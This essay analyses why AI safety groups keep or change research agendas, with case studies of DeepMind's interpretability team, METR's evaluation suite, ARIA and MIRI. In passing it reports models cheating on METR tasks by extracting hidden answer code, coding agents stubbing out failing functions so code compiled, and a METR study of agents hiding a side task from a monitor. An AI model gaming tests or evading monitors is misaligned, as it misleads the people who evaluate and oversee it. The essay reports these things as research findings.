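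The restart test, however, assumes there are no existing staff. Leaders starting with no staff would first ask which problems mattered most and then recruit people to work on them, so they might choose a problem that the filter for comparative advantage now removes. The team has a partial safeguard in its rule that researchers should try simple methods even on problems they chose for their interpretability skills. This can correct a poor choice of method, but it gives the team no evidence that it should have worked on a problem it never took up.

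The team's skills therefore influenced the direction of the pivot but did not prevent it. They made some new work easy to take up, including monitoring with linear probes and investigating strange behavior in new models, and other work hard. This resembles the corridor that Sydow and colleagues describe, in which an organization varies its work around a fixed core, though the team's corridor became wider. Work previously had to both use a model's internals and aim to understand the model, and the team now accepts work that does either. More specialized skills might leave a team fewer options, which may have contributed to the end of MIRI's agent foundations team, whose members studied the mathematics of idealized agents.

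Researchers' tastes also influence what they work on. Google DeepMind's team says that interpretability researchers, itself included, have a strong bias toward exciting and intellectually satisfying techniques. The team adopted a rule of trying simple methods first, partly to counter that bias, but only after spending much of 2024 on a more elaborate technique.

### The case for slower research

Critics object that the new approach gives up long-term understanding for results that are easy to measure. A commenter on Google DeepMind's post argued that important discoveries usually come from open-ended curiosity, and that nobody can say in advance how they will be useful. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Another worry is that research on a model's internals is slow and expensive, so if it must beat simple methods on a chosen task, projects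 that teach people something but improve no score may lose support.

The team agrees that undirected research sometimes leads to discoveries that focused work would miss. It wants some of the field to continue this research, though its members disagree about how much to do. But because curiosity-driven science attracts so many people, the team thinks the next researcher to choose a project would probably achieve more by being pragmatic. It adds that a proxy task can itself test understanding. In one example, researchers gave a model a hidden goal, and other researchers tried to discover it. The two-week limit is also a point for deciding whether to continue, and the team accepts longer periods for work such as designing new model architectures.

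The reply is convincing about autoencoders, which many researchers had studied for well over a year before this team gave them a lower priority. It is weaker for methods that improve slowly. In the numerical example, the better method looked worse for ten projects, so a short trial against a more practiced method would have eliminated it. A rule that helped the team avoid staying too long with one method could therefore keep it from adopting another that needs long practice. Google DeepMind's team recognizes a related danger, that researchers will learn to do well on the proxy task without getting closer to the real goal, and it advises them to keep looking for ways this could happen.

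### AI research assistants

AI tools may change how much these skills are worth. By December 2025, Google DeepMind's team was describing some interpretability investigations as systematic enough for AI agents to carry out. If agents can also write the code for an unfamiliar method and find its common mistakes, beginners will need less practice. If an assistant gave the nonprofit's staff the equivalent of seven earlier projects with the new method and no help with the old one, their first project with the new method would take 20 days, the same as with the familiar method. Most of the time lost by switching would disappear. An assistant that halved the time for every project would leave the break-even point at the thirty-eighth project, though the team would reach it in half as many days.

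The assistance could also favor familiar work, since agents may be most capable where there are many published examples to learn from. Evidence from science as a whole is consistent with this. FQxI's *Risky Business*, an article about caution in science, describes a January 2026 *Nature* study in which James Evans and colleagues analyzed 41 million papers. Researchers who used AI published more than three times as many papers as those who didn't, but the tools favored established fields over new ideas. The most productive researchers may have been the first to adopt AI, so the tools may not account for all the extra papers. Most of the papers also predate today's research agents, and the study did not examine AI safety separately.

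How AI agents affect the difficulty of switching agendas will depend on which of a safety group's skills they replace. Staff who know how to train autoencoders may soon have little advantage over agents, which would give the group one less reason to keep working on autoencoders. The ability to recognize when a striking result is probably an accident of the data should stay valuable for longer, and it is useful in almost any agenda.

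## Accumulated code, datasets and evaluation suites

An organization keeps the code and data its staff built, even after they leave. Suppose the nonprofit worried about AI deception spent 900 working days building its interpretability tools. Those days can't be recovered, so they should not affect what the staff do next. To check that they don't, the staff can ask whether they would choose the same project if another group had built the tools and given them away, since the best project would be the same in both cases.

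There are also good reasons to keep using old tools. A project takes less time when its tools already exist, and a result is more useful when earlier models went through the same test, because staff can then see, for example, whether lies are becoming harder to detect.

### How an old question can win fairly

Suppose the nonprofit must choose whether to keep studying if internal signals reveal a model's lies or start studying if access restrictions would contain a deceptive model. The staff think the new study would be more valuable, but they would first have to build test environments for it.

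| | Old question | New question |
|---|---|---|
| Days to build tools | 0 | 120 |
| Days per study | 30 | 30 |
| Value of a study on its own | 10 | 16 |
| Extra value from comparison with earlier studies | 5 | 0 for the first study, then 5 |

If comparison is ignored, the new question moves ahead at day 330, when the team could have finished seven studies of it, worth 112, or eleven of the old one, worth 110. A team with only one year of funding, about 250 working days, should therefore keep the old question, even though each study of the new one is worth 60 percent more. Including comparison delays the crossover to day 450, when eleven new studies would be worth 226 and fifteen old ones 225.

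The staff could still forget that the new question would build up its own series of results. They would then wrongly conclude that the new question needed 1,920 days, or more than eight years, to catch up.

The old agenda is still entrenched. Under the restart test, a team has no tools or past results for either question, and it would choose the new question because rebuilding the old tools would take 900 days. The switching cost S includes the 120 days of building and the comparisons lost at the start.

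### The streetlight effect

Similar reasoning can lead a whole field to neglect better questions. Economists call this the streetlight effect, after the story of a man who looks for his keys under a lamppost because the light is better there. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024), in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration*, modelled how it can happen when everyone reasons correctly. People in the model choose a project in each of two periods. Nobody knows a project's value until someone tries it, and everyone learns the first-period results before the second period begins.

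In one example, five people choose among five projects. Each project has a 70 percent chance of paying 0, a 10 percent chance of paying 6 and a 20 percent chance of paying 15. If they know nothing more, they try all five. They have a 67 percent chance of finding at least one that pays 15, and each earns 14.6 on average.

Now suppose everyone knows from the start that one project yields 6. Choosing it twice yields 12 for certain, while trying an unknown project first yields 11.4 on average, even with the option of going back to the known one. Everyone therefore chooses the known project, nobody finds one that yields 15, and they all get less than they would have expected without the information.

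The loss arises because each person ignores how much their discoveries would help the others. A leader who directed all five could raise the expected total from 60 to 77 by leaving one person on the known project and sending four to unknown ones. An organization can therefore avoid this problem among its own staff more easily than a field of separate nonprofits can.

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model on 180 people, who searched in groups of five for gems hidden behind mountains. Showing them a medium-value gem at the start lowered group earnings by about 5 percent and the chance of finding the most valuable gem by 56 percent. Showing them a low-value gem had no clear effect. The streetlight effect weakened when people earned nothing if too many of them chose the same mountain, and it disappeared when only one person could profit from each mountain.

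They then looked for the same pattern in research on the genetic causes of disease. Where scientists had found a moderately promising gene before 2000, a later breakthrough was 16 percentage points less likely than where all the early leads were weak. Scientists tend to start earlier on genes that humans share with mice, because those are cheaper to study. The researchers used this to check that the early finds made later breakthroughs less likely.

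This working paper has not been peer reviewed, and nobody has repeated the analysis for AI safety. A nonprofit's software differs from a gem whose value people can see, because it reduces the work a project takes without revealing what the project is worth. The closest parallel to the gem is a free dataset that several groups have already used to write respectable papers.

Machine learning researchers were already concentrating on fewer datasets before today's language models. Koch, Denton and colleagues (2021), in *Reduced, Reused and Recycled*, studied 26,691 papers on 133 kinds of task, such as recognizing faces. They measured concentration with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if papers use all the datasets for a task equally and 1 if they all use the same one. After allowing for the size and age of each task, they found that the coefficient rose by 0.113 between 2015 and 2020, to a median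 of 0.60. The rise was weaker for language tasks. In a much narrower field, *Open Datasets in Learning Analytics* (2026) reports that 67 percent of the 172 datasets in its sample came from earlier publications.

Concentration on a few datasets doesn't prove that researchers chose worse questions. Koch and colleagues point out that shared datasets let researchers compare methods and spare poorer institutions the expense of collecting data. They also warn that relying on too few datasets can give researchers a distorted picture of their field's progress.

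### METR's time-horizon suite

METR, the nonprofit that evaluates frontier AI models, has built an evaluation suite that offers both reuse and comparability. It uses the suite to estimate a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person needs, that the model completes half the time. METR (2026) fits a curve to each model's results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

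Here p is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time t, h is the model's time horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The suite consists of 66 short software tasks, 157 longer tasks mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and five AI research problems. METR estimates how long most of them take by paying professionals to attempt them and averaging the times of those who succeed. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, these professionals have about five years of relevant experience on average and generally work from the same instructions as the AI agents.

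METR (2026) released the current version, Time Horizon 1.1, in January. It expanded the suite from 170 to 228 tasks and raised the number that take a person at least eight hours from 14 to 31. METR had measured human times for only five of those 31 and used estimates for the rest. No task was longer than 30 hours.

Measuring the length of a long task takes many hours because someone has to do the task. Three successful attempts at a 40-hour task would take at least 120 hours of skilled work, and more if anyone failed. Estimating the length takes less work but is less accurate. METR calculated that 80 percent of its estimates fall within a factor of four of a task's true length, compared with a factor of three for a single timed attempt. Tasks also need maintenance. For the January version, METR removed 15 tasks and revised 53, generally because the instructions were confusing, the scoring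 was faulty or a model could easily cheat.

Each extension also adds little to a suite's useful life. METR's trend since 2024 shows the time horizon of the best models doubling every 89 days. If that continued, making the tasks twice as long would keep a suite useful for about 89 more days, and each human attempt at the longest tasks would take twice as many hours.

The models soon reached the limit of what the new suite could measure. In March, METR put the time horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, but the figure fell to about 7 hours when METR left out the publicly available tasks. The five AI research problems accounted for nearly all of the difference. In May, METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

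The June evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was harder still to interpret. The model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that gave the expected answer. METR (2026) estimated a time horizon of 11.3 hours if it counted attempts with cheating as failures, 71 hours if it discarded them, and over 270 hours if it counted them as successes. It considered none of these figures robust. As of early September, METR had not added a model to its public chart since May 8.

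### What changing the software cost METR

METR had run its evaluations on Vivaria, a program it developed in 2023. Despite years of work on Vivaria, METR switched to Inspect with the January version. Inspect is an open-source program from the UK AI Security Institute that many other groups also use.

The move from Vivaria to Inspect still affected comparability. When METR ran its old tasks on both programs, two of five models scored significantly higher on Vivaria. The estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 minutes on Vivaria to 78 on Inspect, while the estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164. These changes were well within the wide margins of error, and the three models that METR ran on the new tasks had very similar results on both programs.

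The larger break in the series came from updating the tasks and from models that METR could not easily retest. METR produced new estimates for only 14 of the 33 models in the old series. Of the rest, some were no longer available, others were too far behind the frontier to affect the trend, and the oldest would have needed substantial changes to the software that lets a model use tools. METR used the old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 to keep a trend going back to 2019. The doubling time since 2023 was 131 days in the new series and 165 in the old one, partly because the mix of tasks had changed.

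A group that values comparability has to accept some of this damage, because an unchanged suite would have become useless sooner. Saturation also makes it less useful to keep adding to the chart, because people learn little about the trend from a new measurement that could mean 11 hours or 270.

METR has since put more effort into other kinds of evidence. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for March to June describes its first Frontier Risk Report, which examined whether AI agents inside four companies could start operating without human permission. The risk report combined benchmarks, eight open-ended challenges, private information from the companies and incident records. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* lists a second round of assessments from August to October 2026.

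The suite therefore did not stop METR from widening its work. But METR had an unusually clear sign that its old measurement was failing, because the models were completing nearly all the tasks. A group would have no such warning if its evaluation still produced precise results on a question that had become less important.

### Tools that outlive an agenda

Some tools are useful in more than one agenda. In a study of monitoring, METR gave AI agents an extra task to attempt alongside one from its existing suite, and had another model look for signs of the extra task. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) for December to February reports that detection depended on the relative strength of the two models. METR had built the original tasks to measure what agents could do, and in this study used them to hide behavior that a monitor should catch. Such reuse lowers S for the new agenda.

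In 2024, Google DeepMind's interpretability team released Gemma Scope, a free collection of sparse autoencoders for the company's Gemma 2 models. After its change of direction, the team still released Gemma Scope 2 for the newer Gemma 3 models in December 2025. Continued tool releases are therefore poor evidence that a team still follows the agenda that led to the first ones.

The second collection required new training, so the team did more than release autoencoders it already had. The extra work was justified if outside researchers would use the tools, since few of them could train such a collection themselves. But free autoencoders also make autoencoder projects cheaper for students and small nonprofits, which could create a streetlight effect by keeping some of them on a method they would not otherwise choose.

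### What AI coding agents make cheaper

If AI agents can rebuild software quickly, old code should give organizations less reason to keep their founding agendas. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes such a rebuild of Bun, a widely used set of tools for running and building JavaScript programs. Bun consisted of 535,496 lines in the programming language Zig, and its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. He estimated that a small team would need a full year, during which it could not fix bugs or add features. Claude agents did it in 11 days under his supervision.

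Sumner works at Anthropic, which makes Claude and owns Bun, so he is not a neutral witness. He also describes several false starts. At one stage, the agents got code to compile by replacing the functions that caused errors with empty placeholders.

Bun's port from Zig to Rust depended on its existing test suite, which contains about a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so it could check the Rust version as readily as the Zig one. Willison (2026) called this a crucial enabling factor. The agents could also copy the original program, and each failed test gave them a definite error to fix. METR found more generally that when progress was easy to check, agents inside AI companies completed software projects that would take experts days or weeks, but they did much worse on problems that required strategic judgment.

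A safety group that wants to move its existing evaluations to new software is in much the same position as Sumner. A group that takes up a new question has no old program to copy, and must first decide what a correct result would look like. Agents can still do much of the programming. If they cut the 120 days of tool-building in the nonprofit's example to 12, the new question would move ahead with its second study, even allowing for comparability. The time needed to write new code is therefore a much weaker reason to keep an old agenda than it was a few years ago.

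AI can't reduce the work of collecting human baselines in the same way, because the baselines measure how long people take. An agent can write a 40-hour task and check its scoring, but a person still has to do the task to show how long it takes. AI may even make human working time harder to measure. In METR's trial of how much AI speeds up software developers, some developers declined to take part or withheld tasks they expected AI to speed up. METR concluded that this kind of trial had become unreliable.

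Running an evaluation also takes staff time as well as computing time. METR says that about a thousand runs should take a day, but that the whole process usually takes at least one to two weeks. Software breaks, tasks need repairs, and several people review the runs that look like cheating. AI agents may speed up the repairs, but when the models under test cheat, people have good reason to keep checking the results themselves.

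AI agents could rewrite an old evaluation program in a few days, but they can't test a model that its developer has withdrawn. A group that changes agenda may therefore be wise to keep running a small version of its old test on each new model, since it can analyze the results later but may never have another chance to collect them.

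## Grant terms and promised deliverables

An organization can stop using its own code at any time, but it may need a funder's consent to change the work a grant pays for. If the nonprofit worried about AI deception took a grant to look for signs of lying inside a model, and its staff now want to design access restrictions instead, it could lose some of that money. This possible loss is part of L, the outside support an organization expects to lose by changing its agenda.

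The size of the loss depends first on whether the money is restricted. A grantee may spend a restricted grant only on the purpose named in the agreement, but may spend an unrestricted grant on anything that serves its mission. Suppose the nonprofit has £1.5 million in the bank, with £1.2 million restricted to interpretability. Its leaders can redirect the other £300,000 immediately, enough to pay three of their twelve researchers £100,000 each for a year. They need a funder's permission or a new grant before the other nine can change subject.

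AI safety funders give both project grants and general support. In 2025 Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) offered about $40 million for technical AI safety research and invited requests for single projects and for general support of existing organizations. The Survival and Flourishing Fund lists many of its grants as general support. The Alignment Project, a £15 million program led by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), is stricter. AISI told applicants in *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025) that the money was not an unrestricted gift and that each grant came with conditions on milestones, deliverables, monitoring and payment.

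### The proposal

Changing agendas is easiest before a funder has agreed to anything, because the applicant only has to write a different proposal, but the rules for choosing winners can still favor the old agenda. Applicants to the Alignment Project first sent a short expression of interest. AISI gave each shortlisted applicant a research sponsor to help turn the idea into a full proposal, which had to pass a separate panel's review on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and capacity. AISI also warned that it was less likely to approve applicants without evidence of delivering work in the field. It would not pay for training, because it expected teams to have the necessary skills already.

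These rules are sensible for projects that last a few months. But the nonprofit can cite three years of papers as evidence of feasibility and capacity if it proposes more interpretability research, whereas it has none to cite for access restrictions, and its staff would have to learn that subject at the nonprofit's own expense. Part of the switching cost S would then come out of the £300,000 that the leaders are free to spend.

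A grant application can also become binding. AISI's parent ministry, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), has published a model contract, the *Grant Funding Agreement*, for the Alignment Project grants that it funds itself. The application, the description of the work, the performance measures and the budget are annexes to that contract. A researcher who promises 500 labelled signals by the fourth month to make her application more convincing may have to report on them even after she has stopped thinking they matter. Other funders in the program may use different terms.

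### Changing the work before the grant ends

The DSIT agreement requires a grantee to spend the money only on the activities it describes. The grantee may not change those activities, but DSIT may change them, their scope and the size of the grant if it gives reasonable written notice. DSIT reviews each grant every month, and can then let the work continue, raise or lower the funding, set new performance measures, demand improvements or end the grant.

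Suppose the nonprofit has a six-month grant of £300,000 on these terms, paid at £50,000 a month, and its staff change their minds after two months.

| What the nonprofit does | Money it loses | Delay before the new work starts |
|---|---|---|
| Finishes the project first | None | 4 months |
| Asks for a change, and DSIT agrees | None | The time it takes to get an answer |
| Ends the grant with 30 working days' notice | About £125,000 | About 6 weeks |
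| Changes the work without asking | Up to £300,000 | None |

The last figure is an upper limit. An unauthorized change would allow DSIT to stop all further payments and demand back what it had already paid. If DSIT thought the nonprofit could fix the breach, it would first give the nonprofit a reasonable chance to do so.

With a grant this short, finishing the project is usually easiest. AISI recommended four to six months for projects it funded directly, but six to 24 months for the program as a whole. On a 24-month grant, staff who changed their minds after two months but finished the project first would wait another 22 months before changing direction.

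The payment schedule discourages smaller departures too. AISI normally pays each month in arrears, after a report on milestones, so the nonprofit pays its researchers first and claims the money back. AISI has said it chose monthly payment in response to feedback, because applicants would otherwise have been paid only when a project was complete, which is hard on small organizations. But a researcher who spends two weeks trying out access restrictions still can't charge that time to an interpretability grant. If all twelve researchers depend on such grants, nobody has paid time to find out whether another agenda would be better. Restricted money can therefore lower w, the weight given to evidence for a change, as well as raise L. DSIT does, however, let holders of its research grants charge for time spent developing proposals for future research grants.

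The wording of milestones also matters. Foresight Institute's *Secure AI Grant* program, which supports AI safety work, may pay for longer or more expensive projects in installments, with later ones depending on progress. If a nonprofit has promised a detector that catches 90 percent of a model's lies, evidence that the method doesn't work puts the next installment at risk, whereas the same evidence would complete the milestone if the nonprofit had promised a report on whether the method works.

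### Renewal

Most of these grants are too short to explain why an agenda survives for years, but a series of overlapping grants can explain it better. Suppose the nonprofit has three equal 18-month grants, with one ending every six months. The day after a new grant starts, the nonprofit's leaders decide to stop accepting new interpretability grants. A third of the staff can change subject after six months, two thirds after a year, and everyone after 18 months.

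Each time a grant comes up for renewal, the leaders can renew it more easily than they can raise money for a new agenda on which they have few results. If they renew it to avoid laying off four people, a third of the staff is committed to interpretability for another 18 months. They could do this many times without ever deciding that interpretability was still the best agenda.

A grantee can also keep its agenda in the hope of a renewal that never comes. AISI wrote in *Our priority research areas* that applications to the Alignment Project would probably reopen in summer 2026. It later wrote in *The Alignment Project* that it was unlikely to run a similar program that year, though it expected to offer other academic grants. A group that had put off changing its agenda so it could apply again would have been waiting for a round that was unlikely to happen.

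### Longer and freer grants

Biomedical research offers some evidence on what happens when funders loosen these terms. In *Incentives and Creativity* (2011), Pierre Azoulay, Joshua Graff Zivin and Gustavo Manso compared two funders. The Howard Hughes Medical Institute funded people instead of projects, for about five years at a time, and it tolerated early failure and gave its scientists great freedom to change direction. The United States National Institutes of Health (NIH) reviewed its grantees more often, expected them to specify their work in advance, and was less forgiving at renewal.

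The study compared 73 Howard Hughes investigators with 393 other scientists who had won prestigious prizes early in their careers, weighted so that the two groups had similar records beforehand. The researchers estimated that Howard Hughes funding raised the number of papers a scientist published by 39 percent, and the number among the most cited 1 percent by 96 percent. Howard Hughes scientists also had more failures, publishing 35 percent more papers that were cited less than any of their earlier work, and they moved further into new subjects.

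The Howard Hughes Medical Institute chooses scientists it expects to do unusually well, so the funding wasn't assigned at random. Its support also differs from an NIH grant in several ways, so the study can't show whether the length, the freedom or the lenient reviews mattered most. Still, the study suggests that an AI safety funder who gave longer and freer grants would see more changes of direction, and would have to accept more failed projects.

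A funder could instead offer restricted money for the new subject. Kyle Myers studied this approach in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using NIH grants set aside for proposals on topics the agency had chosen. He estimated how scientists' decisions to apply depended on the amount of money on offer and on how similar the topic was to their previous work. He concluded that it takes a substantial amount of expected funding to get a scientist to change topics even slightly. He also found that targeted grants might be worth the extra expense, because more productive scientists pursued them.

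If AI safety researchers respond in the same way, a call for work on access restrictions will mostly attract groups that already do similar work. To attract the interpretability nonprofit, the funder would have to pay for its switch to the new topic as well as for the research, and AISI's rule against paying for training excludes part of the cost of switching.

### ARIA's cancelled selection round

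Funders can become attached to their own published plans. The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government body that funds ambitious research, runs a £59 million program called Safeguarded AI. The program's first director, a software engineer named David Dalrymple (known as davidad), wanted to keep frontier AI contained in a secure facility and use it to produce narrower AI systems with mathematical guarantees of safety. Some teams would build the mathematical tools, a new machine learning organization would develop AI systems to use them, and other teams would apply the results to problems such as running energy grids.

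In June 2025 ARIA offered £18 million to a single nonprofit that would do the machine learning. Its call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), required applicants to submit 30 to 50 pages by 1 October, propose their own technical milestones, and obtain pledges of at least £3.6 million from other funders, conditional on winning the award. ARIA allowed changes of method and encouraged applicants to list many research directions because they would want to drop most of them. It also asked them to forecast how much general progress in AI would improve their results.

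That progress led ARIA to end the competition. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (28 November 2025), Dalrymple said that every frontier model of the past year had been more capable than he expected. Many of the abilities the nonprofit was supposed to develop now seemed likely to arrive soon without it. He already thought he would probably select nobody, but "it didn't occur to me" that ARIA could abandon the process so close to the deadline. When he mentioned his doubts to Nora Ammann, the program's technical specialist, and to ARIA's chief technology officer, the technology chief asked, "What if we just stop it right now?" Dalrymple quickly agreed, and ARIA's chief executive approved the decision.

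Dalrymple had fully taken into account the evidence about AI progress, but still expected to keep reading proposals he would probably reject. ARIA's *Term-limited by design* (2026) presents fixed terms for directors, typically three years, as a way to make them cut projects that aren't working. In this case the time limit was not enough, and stopping seemed possible only after a colleague's question.

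The cancellation ended applicants' chance at the £18 million after up to three months of work on a proposal, and the outside pledges lapsed too. According to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* funding page, ARIA had paid up to five teams to prepare for three and a half months. Teams without this support could also compete, but had to prepare at their own expense. But cancelling early spared everyone the remaining stages, including interviews planned for November, of a contest that would probably have had no winner.

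Researchers who already had agreements did better. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* program page lists no changes to the contracts, funding or objectives of the teams building mathematical tools. ARIA later dropped a planned second call for applications in fields such as energy, but let existing projects run to their scheduled end and considered extending a few. The pivot therefore mainly hurt people hoping for money that ARIA had not yet committed. A restricted grant ties researchers to a plan, but it also protects them if the funder honors it after changing its own plans.

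In spring 2026 Ammann succeeded Dalrymple, who became a technical advisor. Ammann explained in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised program thesis of May 2026, that the £18 million had gone to the mathematical tools. ARIA has since given £22 million to eight projects that use AI to prove that software or hardware is secure. In September it opened another funding call, in which teams will work in eight-week cycles and outside experts will try to break what they build. ARIA has told applicants that it may make no awards in some rounds.

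ARIA introduced the November interview by stating that its conviction in the program's vision was unchanged. At that point the pivot looked like a change of research agenda only. By May, the program had also changed its view of what would prevent the harm, which is part of its threat model. The original plan had aimed to build agreement that powerful AI should be deployed only through systems that verify its outputs. Ammann now considered timely international agreement on this less likely, so the program turned to making society more resilient. Mathematical proof remained central to the program throughout.

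### Asking for permission

Funders often allow a change when a grantee asks, so a written restriction may be less of an obstacle than it looks. The DSIT agreement permits any variation that both sides sign, although DSIT may attach conditions. If AI safety funders nearly always agree to changes, the obstacle is the grantee's reluctance to ask. But requests and replies are usually private, so it is hard for outsiders to judge how often funders agree.

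That reluctance can be reasonable. A request to change subject tells the funder that the grantee has lost confidence in the work it promised. Suppose q is the chance that the funder agrees, V is the value of changing now, R is the value of a later renewal, and r is how much a refused request would reduce the chance of that renewal. Leaving aside the time it takes to ask, the grantee should do so if

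q × V > (1 − q) × r × R

Suppose an approved request is worth £100,000 to the nonprofit (V) and renewal of the grant is worth £600,000 (R). If the funder agrees to 70 percent of requests, the nonprofit should ask unless a refusal would cut its chance of renewal by more than 39 percentage points. If its leaders wrongly believe that the funder agrees to only 20 percent, a cut of just over 4 points is enough to stop them from asking. They may then blame the contract for a delay they could have ended by calling the funder.

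A funder can loosen a grant's written terms so that grantees need permission less often. The Gates Foundation's *Sample Terms & Conditions*, an example from outside AI safety, require written approval for changes of more than 10 percent to a budget category, so grantees can make smaller changes on their own. Unrestricted grants remove the need for formal permission, though donors may still have informal expectations.

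If grantees are reluctant to ask for changes, regular conversation may help more than new grant terms. Alignment Project grantees typically have a monthly call with their research sponsor, where they can raise doubts before a milestone is due. A sponsor could use one of those calls to ask what the team would do with the remaining money if it were starting again. If many grantees then asked to change their projects and the funder agreed, their reluctance to ask had been the main obstacle. If the funder refused most of the requests, the grant terms were as restrictive in practice as they were in writing.

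## Public reputation and donor expectations

A nonprofit that honors every grant agreement can still lose money by changing its agenda, because its donors are free to stop giving. Suppose the nonprofit worried about AI deception finishes its last restricted grant and turns from interpretability to access restrictions. One donor gives it £200,000 a year because an adviser called it the best small interpretability group. She must decide whether it is also good at work on access restrictions, and if she has doubts, she can support a different interpretability group instead. Losses like this make up the rest of L, the expected loss of outside support.

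### What supporters value

Donors can seldom judge safety research for themselves, because most papers are too technical for them and nobody can observe a disaster that research prevented. They therefore ask advisers which groups do good work, and the advisers tend to name the group known for each subject. Journalists and job applicants also choose groups by subject. When a new model deceives its users, a reporter calls the nonprofit that studies deception. The article attracts applicants who want to study deception, and their papers lead more reporters to call.

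The nonprofit can't take all of this attention to a new subject. Reporters interested in access restrictions already have other people to call, and the best applicants already have other organizations to apply to.

When an AI safety organization known for using sparse autoencoders to study deception switches to working on access restrictions, the effect on its reputation depends on why people supported it. It loses most of its reputation among people who admired its skill with sparse autoencoders, but keeps most of it among those who see it as the group that takes AI deception seriously, because access restrictions address the same danger. Some supporters may trust the founders' judgment and would still support them if they moved to a different danger.

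### Dependence on a few donors

Jeffrey Pfeffer and Gerald Salancik described the wider problem in *The External Control of Organizations* (1978), the founding work of resource dependence theory. Every organization needs resources that outsiders control, which gives those outsiders influence over what it does. They have the most influence when the organization can't operate for long without the resource, when they can give it to anyone they like, and when few others could supply it. A small AI safety nonprofit usually meets all these conditions, because it depends on donations and only a few donors in the field make large ones.

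The theory predicts that organizations will follow their donors, even if that means changing. If donors lose interest in interpretability, the same dependence on them that kept the nonprofit on that agenda will push it toward another.

The number of donors matters as well as the amount they give. Suppose the nonprofit receives £1.2 million a year, and each donor has a 25 percent chance of leaving after a pivot. The expected loss is £300,000 however many donors there are. With twelve equal donors who decide independently, the nonprofit has about a 5 percent chance of losing half its income or more. With a single donor, it has a 25 percent chance of losing everything. Its leaders could reasonably fear the pivot more with a single donor, even though the expected loss is the same.

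One advantage of having a single donor is that the leaders can ask her before they decide, which they can't do with several hundred people. Donors also don't really decide independently, because many take advice from the same people and notice when others stop giving.

### MIRI's changes of direction

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) has changed direction several times since 2000, and has published enough about its finances to show some of the consequences. Eliezer Yudkowsky founded it with Brian and Sabine Atkins as the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence. According to MIRI, the original goal was to accelerate progress toward smarter-than-human AI. The founders assumed that greater intelligence would bring greater morality.

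Yudkowsky soon decided that this was wrong. By 2003 the institute had reversed its founding aim of building very capable AI as fast as possible and turned to what researchers now call alignment, the problem of making such AI act according to human values. It still hoped that someone would build such AI safely. According to the *Timeline of Machine Intelligence Research Institute*, the institute's stated purpose on its tax forms until 2006 was to "Create a Friendly, self-improving Artificial Intelligence".

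This reversal is evidence against the view that an organization's first years permanently fix its beliefs. But the institute had little reputation to lose at the time, because it had only begun accepting donations in April 2001.

From about 2006 to 2012, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, then called the Singularity Institute, focused on building a community of people who took AI risk seriously. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote the blog posts that led to the forum LessWrong, and the institute organized an annual conference, the Singularity Summit. In 2013 it took its present name and made mathematical research its main work. This research agenda, called agent foundations, used idealized agents to study questions such as when an AI that can rewrite itself would keep its safety properties.

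Donors in that period were paying for technical research. Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, described MIRI in a fundraising appeal as a research nonprofit working on technical obstacles to designing beneficial smarter-than-human AI (Soares, 2015). The drive raised $631,957 from 263 donors, a record for MIRI at the time. A MIRI appeal the following year described the work in much the same way and cited outside evaluators who recommended it.

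In 2017 MIRI's leaders became more worried that smarter-than-human AI might arrive fairly soon. They added a new line of research that needed far more engineering, and kept much of it secret for fear of helping others build dangerous AI. By the end of 2020 they concluded that this research had largely failed. MIRI scaled back its technical program and spent much of the next two years looking for a better plan and explaining its pessimism to other researchers.

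MIRI adopted its present agenda in 2023, when its leaders decided to put communications and policy ahead of research and to aim for an international agreement to halt progress toward smarter-than-human AI. They had lost hope that anyone would solve alignment in time, and the success of ChatGPT had made politicians and the public far more willing to discuss human extinction. One staff member dissented publicly, arguing that research was still MIRI's main advantage in the longer run and that MIRI would make better use of it by doing technical work in support of regulation.

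### The end of the agent foundations team

Some researchers lost their jobs in the pivot. In 2024, MIRI expanded its communications staff and set up a technical governance team, which studies how governments could monitor and stop AI development. It closed the agent foundations team the same year. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding*, Abram Demski (2024) wrote that he had been out of work for a little over a month, and that the decision about the team's future had taken up much of his research time that year.

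Demski kept the agenda. Several people inside and outside MIRI had told him he should continue with roughly the same research, so he applied for grants and invited readers to pay him directly through the subscription site Patreon. He also planned to work more openly, because years of secret research had left him feeling burned out.

Other former members of MIRI had trouble raising money too. In a discussion under MIRI's June newsletter (2024), one participant said that a new network had applied to the Survival and Flourishing Fund on behalf of several of them and received relatively little. Agent foundations still had no institutional home. MIRI later received a $1.6 million matching grant from the same fund for its new strategy. The two applications differed in too many ways for a fair comparison, but they suggest that an organization's name, which departing researchers leave behind, can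 matter more to a funder than its old agenda.

### What stayed the same

In September 2025 Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers, which argues that any company that builds superintelligent AI with anything like current methods will cause human extinction. The book reached seventh place on the New York Times nonfiction list. Scientists and former national security officials endorsed it, though reviewers disagreed sharply about it. MIRI (2025) explained that it would make no net income from the book, because producing and promoting it cost far more than the book earned.

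The book describes the danger MIRI had worked on for over twenty years, in which people lose control of AI systems more intelligent than themselves. MIRI's view of which systems would cause the harm, and how, stayed the same through every change of agenda after 2003, but its view of how to prevent the harm changed. It had hoped that researchers would solve alignment, and it now hopes that governments will stop anyone from building superintelligence until alignment is solved. By the definition used here, this is a partial change of threat model as well as a new agenda.

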